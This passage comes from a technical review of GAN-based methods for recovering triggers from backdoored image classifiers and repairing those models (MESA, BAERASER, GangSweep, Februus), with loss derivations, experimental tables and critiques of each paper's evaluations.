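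The defender can still test any given trigger. Let *F*(*x*) be the ASR of a trigger *x*, a number between 0 and 1. The max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), the method Qiao and colleagues propose, learns the region from this test alone. It sets a series of thresholds β₁, β₂, … and considers, for each one, the set of triggers that exceed it:

$$\bar{\mathcal{X}}_i = \{x : F(x) > \beta_i\}$$

Each set gets its own generator *G_i*, which should produce all the triggers in the set equally often. The sets are nested, since a trigger that works 90 per cent of the time also passes the threshold of 50 per cent. Stacking the sets gives a staircase that approximates *F*. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a trigger with an ASR of 0.73 belongs to the seven sets with the lowest thresholds. If each set adds a step of 0.1, the staircase gives this trigger a value of 0.7.

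A uniform distribution has lower density over a large set than over a small one, so the generators need different weights to make the steps equally high. Each generator's weight should be the volume of its set. For a uniform generator, this equals *e* raised to the power of its entropy, a measure of how widely its outputs are spread. Qiao and colleagues prove that the staircase converges to *F* as the number of thresholds grows, provided every generator covers its set uniformly.

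MESA's implementation is much simpler than the theory. It uses three thresholds, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and patches the model with triggers from one of the generators or from an equal mixture of all three. The experiments therefore test how well individual generators cover their sets, but provide little evidence about the staircase as a whole.

### The loss

Each generator is a small network with three layers that turns 64 random numbers into the 27 colour values of a 3×3 trigger. It minimises

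$$L = \max\big(0,\ \beta_i - F(G_{\theta_i}(z))\big) - \alpha\, \hat{I}_{T_i}\big(G_{\theta_i}(z);\, z'\big)$$

where *z* is the random noise, θ_i are the generator's weights and β_i is its threshold. *Î* estimates how varied the triggers are, using a second network *T_i* and a second, independent batch of noise *z′*. The weight α sets the balance between success and variety.

ASR is a count of successes and has no useful gradient. In training, *F* is therefore the probability that the frozen classifier assigns to the target class when the trigger is stamped on test images. With a threshold of 0.8, a trigger that scores 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss, while triggers that score 0.85 and 0.99 add nothing. Once a trigger has passed the threshold, making it stronger does not lower the loss, and the generator can lower it only by producing more varied triggers. The corresponding term in DeepInspect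 is a negative logarithm, which keeps falling as the trigger gets stronger and so pulls the generator towards a single best pattern.

The second term should reward entropy, which is difficult to compute for high-dimensional outputs. Qiao and colleagues replace it with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a trigger *X* made from noise *Z*,

$$I(X;Z) = h(X) - h(X \mid Z)$$

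where *h*(*X*) is the entropy of the triggers and *h*(*X* | *Z*) is the entropy that remains once the noise is known. The generator always turns the same noise into the same trigger, so they set the last term to zero, which leaves the mutual information equal to the entropy.

They estimate it with a method from Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*. It trains a statistics network *T* that takes a trigger and a noise vector and returns a score. The estimate is

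$$\hat{I} \;=\; \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{matched}} T(x,z) \;-\; \log\Big(\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{unmatched}} e^{T(x,z)}\Big)$$

The first average is over triggers paired with the noise that produced them, and the second is over triggers paired with unrelated noise. The estimate is high when *T* can distinguish the two kinds of pair. If the generator always returns the same trigger, *T* cannot distinguish them, and the best estimate is zero. The estimate can reach log 2, or 0.69, for a generator with two equally likely and clearly different triggers, and log 100, or 4.61, for one with a hundred such triggers.

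The derivation has a weak step. For continuous values, the entropy that remains when the noise is known is minus infinity, not zero, so the mutual information is infinite, as *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) explains. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes the same point about networks without internal randomness. On a computer, rounding keeps the mutual information finite. *GILBO* (2018) puts the limit at 26 bits for each 32-bit number between −1 and 1, still far more than a useful measure of variety among triggers would need. Because mutual information has no upper bound, Belghazi and colleagues limited the size of its gradient when they trained GANs with it.

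The second term in MESA's loss is therefore better understood as encouraging variety than as measuring entropy. The convergence proof requires exactly uniform generators, so it does not apply to the implementation. Experiments are needed to show whether the generators spread out enough.

Qiao and colleagues first varied α at a threshold of 0.8 and sampled 2,000 triggers from each generator. With α at 0, the generator produced only a few distinct patterns. With α at 10, its triggers spread far beyond the set it was supposed to cover, and their average ASR was low. They used 0.1 and report that any value from 0.1 to 1 works. They then held α at 0.1 and lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.5. The range of triggers grew each time and mostly contained the previous one, which roughly matches the theory.

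MESA is a generative model but not a GAN. It has no discriminator and uses no real samples, and the classifier that scores the triggers stays frozen. It trains a second network alongside the generator, but both are trained to raise the same estimate, whereas a GAN's generator and discriminator have opposing objectives. MESA's variety term comes from GAN research, where Belghazi and colleagues added it to the generator's objective to prevent mode collapse, the tendency of a GAN's generator to produce too few kinds of output.

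### Fifty-one backdoors

A 3×3 patch of black and white pixels has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Qiao and colleagues treated patterns as equivalent if rotation, reflection or swapping black and white turns one into the other, which left 51. They used each one as the trigger for a backdoor in a ResNet-18 that was 95.0 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1 per cent of the training images and stamping the trigger at random positions. The attacks did not reduce clean accuracy, and their attack success rates ranged from 92.3 to 99.8 per cent.

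The defence experiments used 8,000 of the 10,000 test images to train the generators and patch the model, and the other 2,000 for evaluation. A baseline patched the same models with a single trigger found by optimising its pixels directly. This simulates Neural Cleanse but has no mask, because the experiment fixes the trigger's size in advance. A second comparison patched the models with the attacker's true trigger, to show how well the repair could work if the defender recovered the trigger perfectly.

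With the threshold at 0.9, MESA reduced the ASR to between 1.2 and 5.9 per cent, with a mean of 3.4. Patching with the true trigger reduced it to a mean of 2.4 per cent. The baseline, which patched with a single recovered trigger, left an ASR of between 2.4 and 51.4 per cent. It did about as well as MESA on some backdoors, but on others its results varied widely between runs. Qiao and colleagues observed no loss of clean accuracy after patching with MESA.

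The baseline received the same clean images and the same amount of retraining, so ordinary fine-tuning cannot explain the difference. But the comparison favours MESA in two ways. Qiao and colleagues searched for each single trigger for 5 epochs but trained each generator for 50. The two searches use different optimisers and need not take equally long, but the paper does not show that the shorter one had converged. They also ran the baseline ten times for each backdoor but patched with only one of the ten recovered triggers at a time. Patching with all ten together would have shown whether a defender needs a generator or could get enough variety by repeating the simple search. According to the appendix, the mixture of three generators supplied only ten different triggers, so ten may well be enough.

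The 5.9 per cent figure also depends on knowing the best threshold. Qiao and colleagues chose it by measuring the ASR of the original trigger after each repair, which a real defender cannot do. They recommend the equal mixture when the best threshold is unknown. The ASR stayed below 9.1 per cent for every backdoor across the mixture and all three thresholds, so 9.1 per cent is the fairer worst case.

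A high threshold suited these attacks because every original trigger worked more than 92 per cent of the time. A trigger that worked only 70 per cent of the time would fall outside the set that the 0.9 generator learns. According to the appendix, a poorly chosen threshold can make the recovered set too sparse or too narrow to include the original.

One model backdoored with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the same pattern with black and white exchanged, and to a series of patterns in between. A search that recovers a single pattern can therefore mislead, because it might return the inverse, which works as a trigger but differs from the attacker's at all nine pixels. Qiao and colleagues do not explain why the model responded to the other patterns. A checkerboard and its inverse contain the same smaller pieces, shifted by one pixel, so a network that detects alternating pixels might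 respond to both.

### Finding the target class

MESA detects the target class by training a generator for every class and checking how often its triggers work. At a threshold of 0.8, the average attack success rate was above 94.3 per cent for the true target in all 51 models and below 5.8 per cent for every other class. MESA compares the success rates of triggers of a fixed size, whereas Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of triggers that reach a fixed success rate. MESA can therefore judge each class on its own rather than against a median, so it should still detect the infected classes when there are several. Qiao and colleagues planted only one backdoor per model, so they did not test this.

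The gap is wide because the trigger is small. Without a backdoor, nine pixels at a random position rarely change a classifier's prediction, but a larger patch can. If the defender had to search for larger triggers, the scores of the clean classes would probably rise.

### What the defender must already know

MESA assumes the defender knows the approximate size of the trigger, and the experiments used the exact size and the attacker's rule for placing the trigger. Every trigger was a 3×3 square. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a convolutional generator could produce larger, structured patterns and that adding a transparency value for each pixel would allow other shapes, but they tested neither. The 8,000 clean images are also far more than many defenders have, and DeepInspect was built for a defender with none.

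NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, asked in its meta-review for more on the choice of triggers and on whether the classes are equivalent. The appendix adds ten randomly coloured triggers, still 3×3 squares, tested on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, with randomly chosen targets on the latter. After patching, the average ASR was about 2 per cent, slightly lower than for the black-and-white triggers.

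*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), which proposes a competing repair method, independently tested MESA with fewer images, using 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training data. Patching with the recovered triggers reduced the ASR of a BadNets attack from 100 per cent to 4.96 per cent, compared with 3.91 per cent when patching with the true trigger. For a clean-label attack, the ASR after patching was 31.23 per cent with the recovered triggers and 25.23 per cent with the true one. MESA had recovered useful triggers in both cases. Most of the ASR that remained in the clean-label case was due to the patching, so a more accurate generator could not have removed it.

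### Unlearning by gradient ascent (BAERASER, 2022)

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, kept MESA's trigger recovery but changed how the model is repaired. Their method, BAERASER, uses machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen examples from a trained model, in this case images with recovered triggers. They decided against a GAN because they expected it to perform poorly on high-dimensional triggers.

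BAERASER trains a generator for every threshold and every class with the same loss as MESA, and keeps the triggers whose attack success rate exceeds a set level. It then makes the attacker's label less likely by gradient ascent on the loss that the attacker originally minimised, whereas patching would teach the model the correct label of each stamped image.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss can keep rising long after the model has stopped choosing the attacker's label. The cross-entropy loss for that label is 0.01 when the model gives it a probability of 0.99, 2.30 at 0.1 and 6.91 at 0.001. Liu and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent noticeably damaged accuracy on clean images. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports similar behaviour in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, where gradient ascent could remove a backdoor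 but was unstable and often went too far.

BAERASER adds two forms of protection:

$$L_U = \kappa\big[\ell(y_c, f_\theta(x_c)) - \ell(y_b, f_\theta(x_b))\big] + \rho \sum_k \omega_k\, \lvert\theta_k - \theta_{0,k}\rvert$$

Here *f_θ* is the classifier with weights θ, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The clean image *x_c* has the correct label *y_c*, the image *x_b* carries a recovered trigger, and *y_b* is the target class. Minimising *L_U* lowers the loss on clean images and raises it on triggered ones. The sum penalises changes in each weight θ_k from its original value θ_{0,k}, and the constants κ and ρ balance the two parts.

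The factor ω_k determines how strongly the penalty holds each weight in place:

$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{N}\left\lvert\frac{\partial\, \ell(y_c, f_\theta(x_c))}{\partial \theta_k}\right\rvert$$

where *N* is the number of clean images. A weight that strongly affects the loss on clean images has a large ω_k and can hardly move, while one that barely affects it can change freely. BAERASER recalculates these factors at every step, so the penalty grows when unlearning begins to harm clean accuracy.

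Liu and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 models with 5 per cent of the clean data. They used BadNets, the Trojan Attack and IMC, which combines a backdoor with an adversarial attack, each with triggers of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels. As one baseline, they recovered triggers with MESA and then fine-tuned the model. The table gives percentages averaged over the nine combinations of attack and trigger size.

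| Dataset | ASR before | Accuracy before | ASR, MESA and fine-tuning | Accuracy, MESA and fine-tuning | ASR, BAERASER | Accuracy, BAERASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.74 | 98.76 | 39.75 | 96.96 | 0.87 | 98.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.72 | 99.13 | 46.19 | 96.29 | 1.22 | 98.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.26 | 83.92 | 45.49 | 71.07 | 8.18 | 74.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.17 | 54.78 | 49.32 | 45.34 | 7.68 | 48.28 |

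According to the abstract, BAERASER reduces ASR by 99 per cent on average, but the average of these four rows is about 95 points. According to the introduction, accuracy falls by less than 5 per cent. This is true of the average over the four datasets, but BAERASER lost 9.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on CIFAR-100, the two harder datasets.

The results also differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, MESA with fine-tuning left an ASR of 9 to 11 per cent and BAERASER left 5 to 8, with similar accuracy. Against the Trojan Attack, MESA with fine-tuning left about 58 per cent and BAERASER 6 to 9. Against IMC, MESA with fine-tuning left 64 to 75 per cent and BAERASER 9 to 13. Both methods start from the same kind of recovered trigger, so most of BAERASER's advantage on the two harder attacks should come from the unlearning step.

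That advantage may be partly due to a weak baseline. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, fine-tuning on clean images alone removed most or all of the Trojan Attack. Those experiments used different models and data, but the baseline here also used recovered triggers and still left 58 per cent, so its training settings may have been unsuitable.

The results extend MESA's trigger recovery from 3×3 patterns to 7×7 colour triggers, which have 147 values instead of 27. Liu and colleagues say BAERASER tends to work better on larger triggers because they are more distinctive. For BadNets, this holds on CIFAR-10, where the remaining ASR falls from 7.96 to 4.66 per cent as the trigger grows. But the remaining ASR rises from 0.23 to 1.08 per cent on MNIST and from 2.20 to 3.81 per cent on CIFAR-100.

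The defender uses the ratio ρ/κ to trade accuracy for a lower ASR. For the Trojan Attack on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.001 left an ASR of 4.36 per cent but reduced accuracy by 21 points, to 62.81 per cent. A ratio of 100 reduced accuracy by only 8.5 points but left an ASR of 30.39 per cent.

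## Generating a separate mask for each image (GangSweep, 2020)

The generator in *GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) takes a clean image and returns a mask made for that image, which should make the classifier assign the image to a suspected target class. A mask here is the pattern the defender adds to the image, whereas Neural Cleanse uses the word for a map of how strongly a pattern covers each pixel. The generators in DeepInspect and MESA instead start from random noise and produce triggers meant to work on any image.

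The defender looks for a backdoor by comparing the masks. If one small trigger moves every image into the target class, the generator can return much the same mask for all of them, but without a backdoor it has to change each image differently. Zhu and colleagues show this on an MNIST model with a trigger in the lower right corner and 8 as the target class. The masks that pushed a 2 and a 6 towards 8 were very similar and resembled the trigger. The masks that pushed the same digits towards 0, a clean class, looked random and differed from each other.

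GangSweep needs the model and a small set of correctly labelled clean images, while DeepInspect needs no images. Zhu and colleagues criticise Neural Cleanse for relying on training data, but Neural Cleanse's search works with any correctly labelled clean images.

### Training one generator per class

The generator *G* is a ResNet of a type that other researchers had used to turn images of one kind into another, such as photographs into paintings. It outputs a pattern *G*(*x*) of the same size as the image *x*, scaled to values between 0 and 1. The frozen classifier *f* then scores the sum *x* + *G*(*x*). Zhu and colleagues call this a GAN, but like DeepInspect it has no trained discriminator. DeepInspect trains one generator for all classes, whereas GangSweep trains a new one for every candidate class *t*, with these losses:

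$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} f(x+G(x))_i - f(x+G(x))_t,\; k\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{pert}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert G(x)\rVert_2\big], \qquad L = L_{\text{pert}} + \alpha L_{\text{adv}}$$

*L*_adv measures how far the candidate class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. If the candidate scores 2 and the highest-scoring other class scores 9, the loss is 7. Zhu and colleagues set *k* to 0, so the loss stays at zero once the candidate has the highest score. *L*_pert is the average of the masks' L2 norms, where each norm is the square root of the sum of a mask's squared values.

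The weight α starts at 2 and then depends on which loss is larger:

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 & \text{if } L_{\text{pert}} > L_{\text{adv}} \\ 2 & \text{if } L_{\text{pert}} < L_{\text{adv}} \end{cases}$$

While the masks fail badly, misclassification has more weight in the loss than mask size. Once they all work, *L*_adv is zero and the generator can lower its loss only by shrinking them, until some images return to their original class. Training should therefore settle near the smallest masks that still work.

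The published description leaves the scale of the two losses unclear. Zhu and colleagues call the outputs of *f* probabilities, so *L*_adv is never more than 1 and an empty mask adds at most 2 to the loss. But a 4×4 white square on the black background of an MNIST digit has an L2 norm of 4, so the generator would get a lower loss by returning an empty mask. The loss makes sense if *f* gives logits, the classifier's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities, which can differ by 10 or more. It would also make sense if *L*_pert were on a smaller scale.

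### Measuring agreement between masks

The persistence of a mask is the probability that it also works on other images of the same class:

$$P_{x\sim X}\big(f(x+G(x_c)) = t\big)$$

Here *x_c* is the image for which the generator made the mask, and *x* is another image from the same class. To estimate this, the defender picks some images from each class, generates a mask for each image, and adds that mask to the other chosen images of the same class. If the classifier labels more than 90 per cent of the masked images as *t*, GangSweep treats *t* as suspicious. Because it compares images within a single class, GangSweep can also detect a backdoor that works only on images from a particular class, which the basic Neural Cleanse search misses.

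High persistence does not prove that there is a backdoor, because a clean classifier may also have patterns that fool it on many images. GangSweep therefore computes two more statistics from the logits φ, with *x′* = *x* + *G*(*x*):

$$V = \operatorname{var}\big(\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\big), \qquad D = \max\varphi(x') - \max\varphi(x)$$

The shift variance *V* is low when the masks change the logits in much the same way on every image. The formula does not show what the variance is taken over, but it must be the images. A backdoor trigger that raises one class's logit and lowers the rest would produce a shift with high variance across classes.

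The shift distance *D* is the highest logit after adding the mask minus the highest logit before. Suppose the highest logit for a clean road sign is 20. A trigger that raises the target class's logit to 35 gives a distance of 15. A mask for a clean class only has to make that class's logit slightly higher than the others, perhaps at 8, which gives a distance of −12. In Zhu and colleagues' plot for a clean GTSRB model, the distances range from roughly −40 to −10.

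GangSweep converts both statistics to z-scores in the same way that Neural Cleanse scores its mask norms, but keeps the sign, so a class below the median gets a negative score. Zhu and colleagues define the anomaly index as (*Z_V* + *Z_D*)/2 and flag a class above 2. Taken literally, this formula would hide the backdoor. The target class should have a low variance and a large distance, so *Z_V* is negative and *Z_D* positive, and scores of −4 and 4 would average to zero. The variance score needs the opposite sign:

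$$AI = \frac{Z_D - Z_V}{2}$$

Taking absolute values would avoid the cancellation, but it would also flag classes with an unusually high variance or short distance, which are not signs of a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues presumably reversed the sign in their code, since they describe looking for an outlier with a small variance and a large distance.

GangSweep justifies its cutoff of 2 by a 95 per cent confidence level, which applies to a single z-score, but its index is the average of two. If the two scores are independent and normal, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.71, so an index of 2 is 2.8 standard deviations from the centre and the cutoff is stricter than the 95 per cent level implies.

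### Detection results

Zhu and colleagues tested one backdoored model on each of five datasets. For MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, they used BadNets with a 4×4 white square. For VGG-Face, a face recogniser with 2,622 identities, they used the Trojan Attack with a 60×60 trigger. The fifth model classified ten ImageNet classes and was backdoored with a hidden-trigger attack. In this clean-label attack, the poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class, but the network's internal features for them resemble those of images with the trigger. The trigger stays secret until the attacker uses it. The attack made the model misclassify images from a single source class as the target class 76.8 per cent of the time.

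Zhu and colleagues report that GangSweep detected all five backdoors, with results averaged over ten runs. Their plot of the anomaly indices covers four datasets and leaves out VGG-Face. The validation set for that model has 2,622 images, an average of one per identity, but measuring persistence requires at least two images of the same person. They do not explain how they handled this.

They also compared the combined index with each statistic alone, using models with one, two and four triggers. The table lists the classes each test flagged, with scores in brackets.

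| Model | True target | Persistence | Distance alone | Variance alone | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 and 7 (8.1) | none (1.37) | 1 (4.39) |
| GTSRB, two triggers | 37 | 37 | 37 (7.47) | 38 (2.09) | 37 (3.63) |
| CIFAR-10, four triggers | 4 | 0, 1, 2 and 4 | 4 (4.37) | none (1.48) | 4 (2.27) |

On its own, each statistic flagged at least one wrong class on one of the three models, and only the combined index was right on all of them. On CIFAR-10, the masks for three clean classes passed the 90 per cent persistence threshold.

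The variance seems to have contributed very little. If the distance scores in the table belong to the true targets, each target's variance score is twice the combined index minus the distance score. That gives 0.68 on ImageNet, −0.21 on GTSRB and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, so the targets' variance was close to the median. Averaging in a score this small roughly halves the index, which is why the CIFAR-10 model with four triggers only narrowly passed the cutoff. The averaging may still have helped on ImageNet, where distance alone also flagged class 7.

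Larger and more transparent triggers also produced some narrow results. Zhu and colleagues used a Firefox logo as the trigger on GTSRB, first at different sizes and then covering the whole 32×32 image at different transparencies.

| Trigger | GangSweep index | Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|
| Logo, 4×4 pixels | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| Logo, 8×8 pixels | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| Logo, 12×12 pixels | 8.47 | 1.8 |
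| Logo, 16×16 pixels | 2.55 | 1.6 |
| Whole image, transparency 0.1 | 8.47 | 5.47 |
| Whole image, transparency 0.2 | 6.75 | 3.06 |
| Whole image, transparency 0.4 | 3.35 | 1.8 |
| Whole image, transparency 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.6 |

GangSweep flagged only the correct class every time. Neural Cleanse missed four of the eight backdoors and also flagged a clean class at a transparency of 0.2. However, an average index of 2.10 is barely above the threshold of 2, and some individual runs may have fallen below it. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. Neural Cleanse did worse here than in its original tests on road signs, where it detected triggers slightly larger than the 12×12 logo.

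GangSweep describes the transparency scale as running from less to more transparent. If so, Neural Cleanse did best against a nearly opaque logo covering the whole image, which is about the largest trigger possible, yet it missed a 12×12 logo because that logo was too large. The results would be easier to understand if the scale measured opacity instead, because a fainter logo needs a smaller mask.

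Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, used GangSweep as a baseline for their own method and measured the share of backdoored classes that each detector found. On GTSRB, when the trigger was a pattern of stripes over the whole image, GangSweep found 81 per cent and Neural Cleanse 10 per cent, which supports the claim that GangSweep handles large triggers better. When the trigger was a small BadNets patch on the same dataset, GangSweep found 80 per cent and Neural Cleanse 70 per cent.

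GangSweep did worse on faces. In a PubFig model whose trigger was a coloured square over the face, it found 56 per cent of the backdoored classes and Neural Cleanse found 95 per cent. When the trigger was a smile, GangSweep found 62 per cent and Neural Cleanse 72 per cent. Sun and colleagues observed that on face models the older methods tend to reconstruct the target person's features instead of the trigger. GangSweep's masks for the coloured square caused misclassification 97 per cent of the time, but they looked much less like the real trigger than Neural Cleanse's masks did. Sun and colleagues designed a rival method, so they had little reason to tune GangSweep carefully, though they had equally little reason to tune Neural Cleanse.

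Like Zhu and colleagues, they found that GangSweep is faster than Neural Cleanse on large images. On PubFig, it took 57 seconds per sample, compared with 250. Zhu and colleagues reported that GangSweep was 8.3 times faster on VGG-Face but slower on CIFAR-10, where it took 913 seconds per model, compared with 653.

### Do GANs recover "on-manifold" triggers?

Zhu and colleagues explain GangSweep's results in terms of the data manifold, the thin surface that realistic images occupy within the space of all possible images. Most combinations of pixel values fall outside it and look like noise. They argue that ordinary gradient methods fool a classifier by moving an image off this surface. A backdoor, however, becomes part of the surface that the classifier learns in training. Their generator resembles an auto-encoder, which compresses an image before rebuilding it, so they expect its masks to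 stay close to the surface and reproduce the trigger.

As evidence, Zhu and colleagues compared the generator with three gradient methods on a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger was a 3×3 white square. For two car images, the gradient methods produced masks that looked random and had little in common, while the generator's masks were similar and resembled the square. But the researchers limited the gradient methods to masks with an L2 norm of 0.1. On a mid-grey background, the white square has a norm of about 2.6 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no method could have recovered the trigger under that limit.

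The gradient methods also treated each image separately, whereas the generator learned from many images at once. Training a network to find small changes for thousands of images favours reusing one change that works on all of them. This would make its masks similar whether or not they lie on a manifold. Neural Cleanse also optimises over many images at once, so it is a fairer comparison than the three methods in this experiment.

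GangSweep's loss does not favour realistic images, and GangSweep has no discriminator trained on real images that could do so. The generators for clean classes have the same architecture as those for backdoored classes but produce varied, random-looking masks, so the architecture's compression alone does not force a mask to resemble a trigger.

In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) found a form of persistence without using a generator. They computed a perturbation for each image by gradient ascent and added it to other images. They confined the perturbations to a few pixels but allowed them to be much larger than Zhu and colleagues did. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, this changed the predicted class 8 per cent of the time in clean models and 30 to 81 per cent of the time in backdoored ones. A detector based on this effect had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 to 0.90 on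 three rounds of the TrojAI benchmark. Masks therefore transfer between images because of the backdoored classifier, and a defender can measure this without a GAN.

Zhu and colleagues add that triggers may be low-frequency patterns, which change gradually across the image, while ordinary adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. Most of their own triggers do not fit this description because they have sharp edges. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found that many existing attacks leave strong high-frequency traces, which they used to detect triggers with a detection rate of 98.5 per cent.

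GangSweep's ability to recover several triggers may come from the L2 norm in its loss rather than from its generator. In one CIFAR-10 model, the attacker stamped a square in either the left or the right corner, and one square was enough to activate the backdoor. GangSweep's masks showed both. Its loss has no term that rewards finding every trigger, but it penalises the L2 norm, which is smaller when the same total change is spread over more pixels. One 4×4 square at full strength has an L2 norm of 4, while two squares at half strength have a norm of 2.8. If their effects on the classifier add up, the pair achieves the same result with a smaller penalty. The L1 norm that Neural Cleanse uses is 16 in both cases, so including the second square would not reduce the penalty. Zhu and colleagues did not test the generator and the norm separately.

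### Patching and the rise in accuracy

GangSweep repairs a model by fine-tuning it for three epochs, using the generated masks as triggers. For MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used 10 per cent of the clean validation data and another 10 per cent with masks added. For VGG-Face and ImageNet, they used the entire validation set and masked copies of its images. The table also includes the accuracy of a model they trained without poisoned data.

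| Dataset | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Never-poisoned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8 | 0.24 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.9 | 0.15 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 0.44 | 82.5 | 91.4 | 83.5 |
| VGG-Face | 97.1 | 5.60 | 70.8 | 80.6 | 74.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.8 | 9.60 | 96.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 |

The ASR on the first three datasets was among the lowest then reported for this kind of defence. In further tests on CIFAR-10, it fell below 1 per cent for models with one, two or four triggers, and for the model with a trigger in either corner. Neural Cleanse did much worse when the trigger could move. When Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the images horizontally, which moves the trigger to the opposite side, the ASR was 74.9 per cent after patching with Neural Cleanse and 0.6 per cent after patching with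 GangSweep.

Clean accuracy is harder to explain. Every patched model was at least as accurate as its never-poisoned counterpart, and the CIFAR-10 model was 7.9 points more accurate. The backdoor had lowered accuracy by only one point, so removing it cannot account for the whole gain. The generated masks do not account for it either, because patching with Neural Cleanse raised the same model to 91.1 per cent.

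The CIFAR-10 models may have been undertrained, since the ResNet-18 in the MESA experiments reached 95.0 per cent. Still, a gain of almost nine points is large for three epochs of training on a fifth of a validation set. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Detect and remove watermark in deep neural networks via generative adversarial networks*, added a discriminator to this approach and used it to remove ownership watermarks, which are backdoors that owners plant to prove a model is theirs. Their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 lost two to three points of accuracy. Fine-tuning the never-poisoned model in the same way would have shown how much of GangSweep's gain came from the extra training.

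Another possible cause is an overlap between the images used for fine-tuning and those used for testing. Zhu and colleagues list 2,622 test images for VGG-Face and 1,000 for ImageNet, the same sizes as the validation sets they used for fine-tuning. If these are the same images, the accuracy after patching is training accuracy, which is normally higher than accuracy on new images. The ASR would also be too low, because the model had already learned the correct labels for those images with the recovered trigger on them. An attacker using different images might succeed more often than 5.6 or 9.6 per cent of the time.

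Zhu and colleagues do not state whether the fine-tuning and test sets were separate. The rise in accuracy on VGG-Face does not prove an overlap, since patching also made a similar face model more accurate in the original tests of Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10, an overlap of the size they describe could not explain the gain. If a tenth of the 10,000 test images had been in the fine-tuning set and the model had learned them perfectly, accuracy would have risen from 82.5 to about 84.3 per cent. With a fifth of them, it would have reached 86.0 per cent, well short of the reported 91.4 per cent.

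## Restoring and translating images with GANs (2019–2020)

Februus and NNoculation, two defences from 2019 and 2020, can train an ordinary GAN because they have real samples to learn from, unlike DeepInspect, MESA and GangSweep. Februus trains its GAN on clean images to fill gaps in them. NNoculation trains its GAN to imitate triggered images, which become available only once an attacker sends them.

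### Cutting out the decisive region (Februus)

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) is meant for systems such as self-driving cars, which must act on every road sign and can't reject a suspicious one. For each image, it removes the region that most influenced the prediction, fills the gap and passes the result to the unchanged classifier. The defender needs the classifier's weights, clean unlabelled images, and a labelled test set for choosing one setting.

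Februus finds the region with GradCAM, an existing method for explaining a classifier's predictions. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps *a_i*, each of which records where in the image some feature appears. GradCAM measures how strongly each map supports the predicted class *c*, then adds up the maps with those weights:

$$\alpha_i^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a_i^{kl}}, \qquad H^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^c\, a_i\Big)$$

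Here *y^c* is the logit of the predicted class, *k* and *l* are positions in the map, and *Z* is the number of positions. If a map has weight 2 and value 3 at some position, it adds 6 to the heatmap *H^c* there. The ReLU function sets negative totals to zero, so only evidence for the prediction remains. A trigger overrides the rest of the image, so the heatmap of a triggered image should be strongest on the trigger.

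A sensitivity setting determines how much of the highlighted area Februus replaces with a grey box. Doan and colleagues choose it once per task so that Februus removes as large a region as possible while accuracy on restored held-out images falls by less than 2 per cent.

### Filling the gap

The generator *G* receives an image *x* with a masked region *M* and returns a completed image *x̃*. Two discriminators judge the result. The global one looks at the whole image, and the local one looks only at the filled region, where a poor restoration is easiest to spot. Each minimises

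$$L_D = \mathbb{E}[D(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}[D(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla D(\hat{x})\rVert_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

This is the loss of a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator returns an unbounded score instead of a probability. The first two terms reward low scores for restored images and high scores for real ones. The third makes training more stable by keeping the slope of the score close to 1 at *x̂*, a blend of a real and a restored image.

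The generator minimises

$$L_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M\odot(\tilde{x}-x)\rVert_2\big] - \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{global}}(\tilde{x})] + \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{local}}(\tilde{x})]\big)$$

The first term compares the filled region with the original pixels. On its own, it favours a blurry result wherever several fillings are possible. The discriminators can use blur to identify generated images, so training against them moves the generator towards sharp detail. The generator is trained on clean images with masks of random size and position, so training requires no images with triggers.

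### Februus on clean and triggered images

Doan and colleagues tested Februus on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, a set of Belgian road signs (BTSR), and images of 170 people from the face dataset VGGFace2. The triggers were a flower, a Post-it note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo. The last two columns give accuracy after Februus processed the images.

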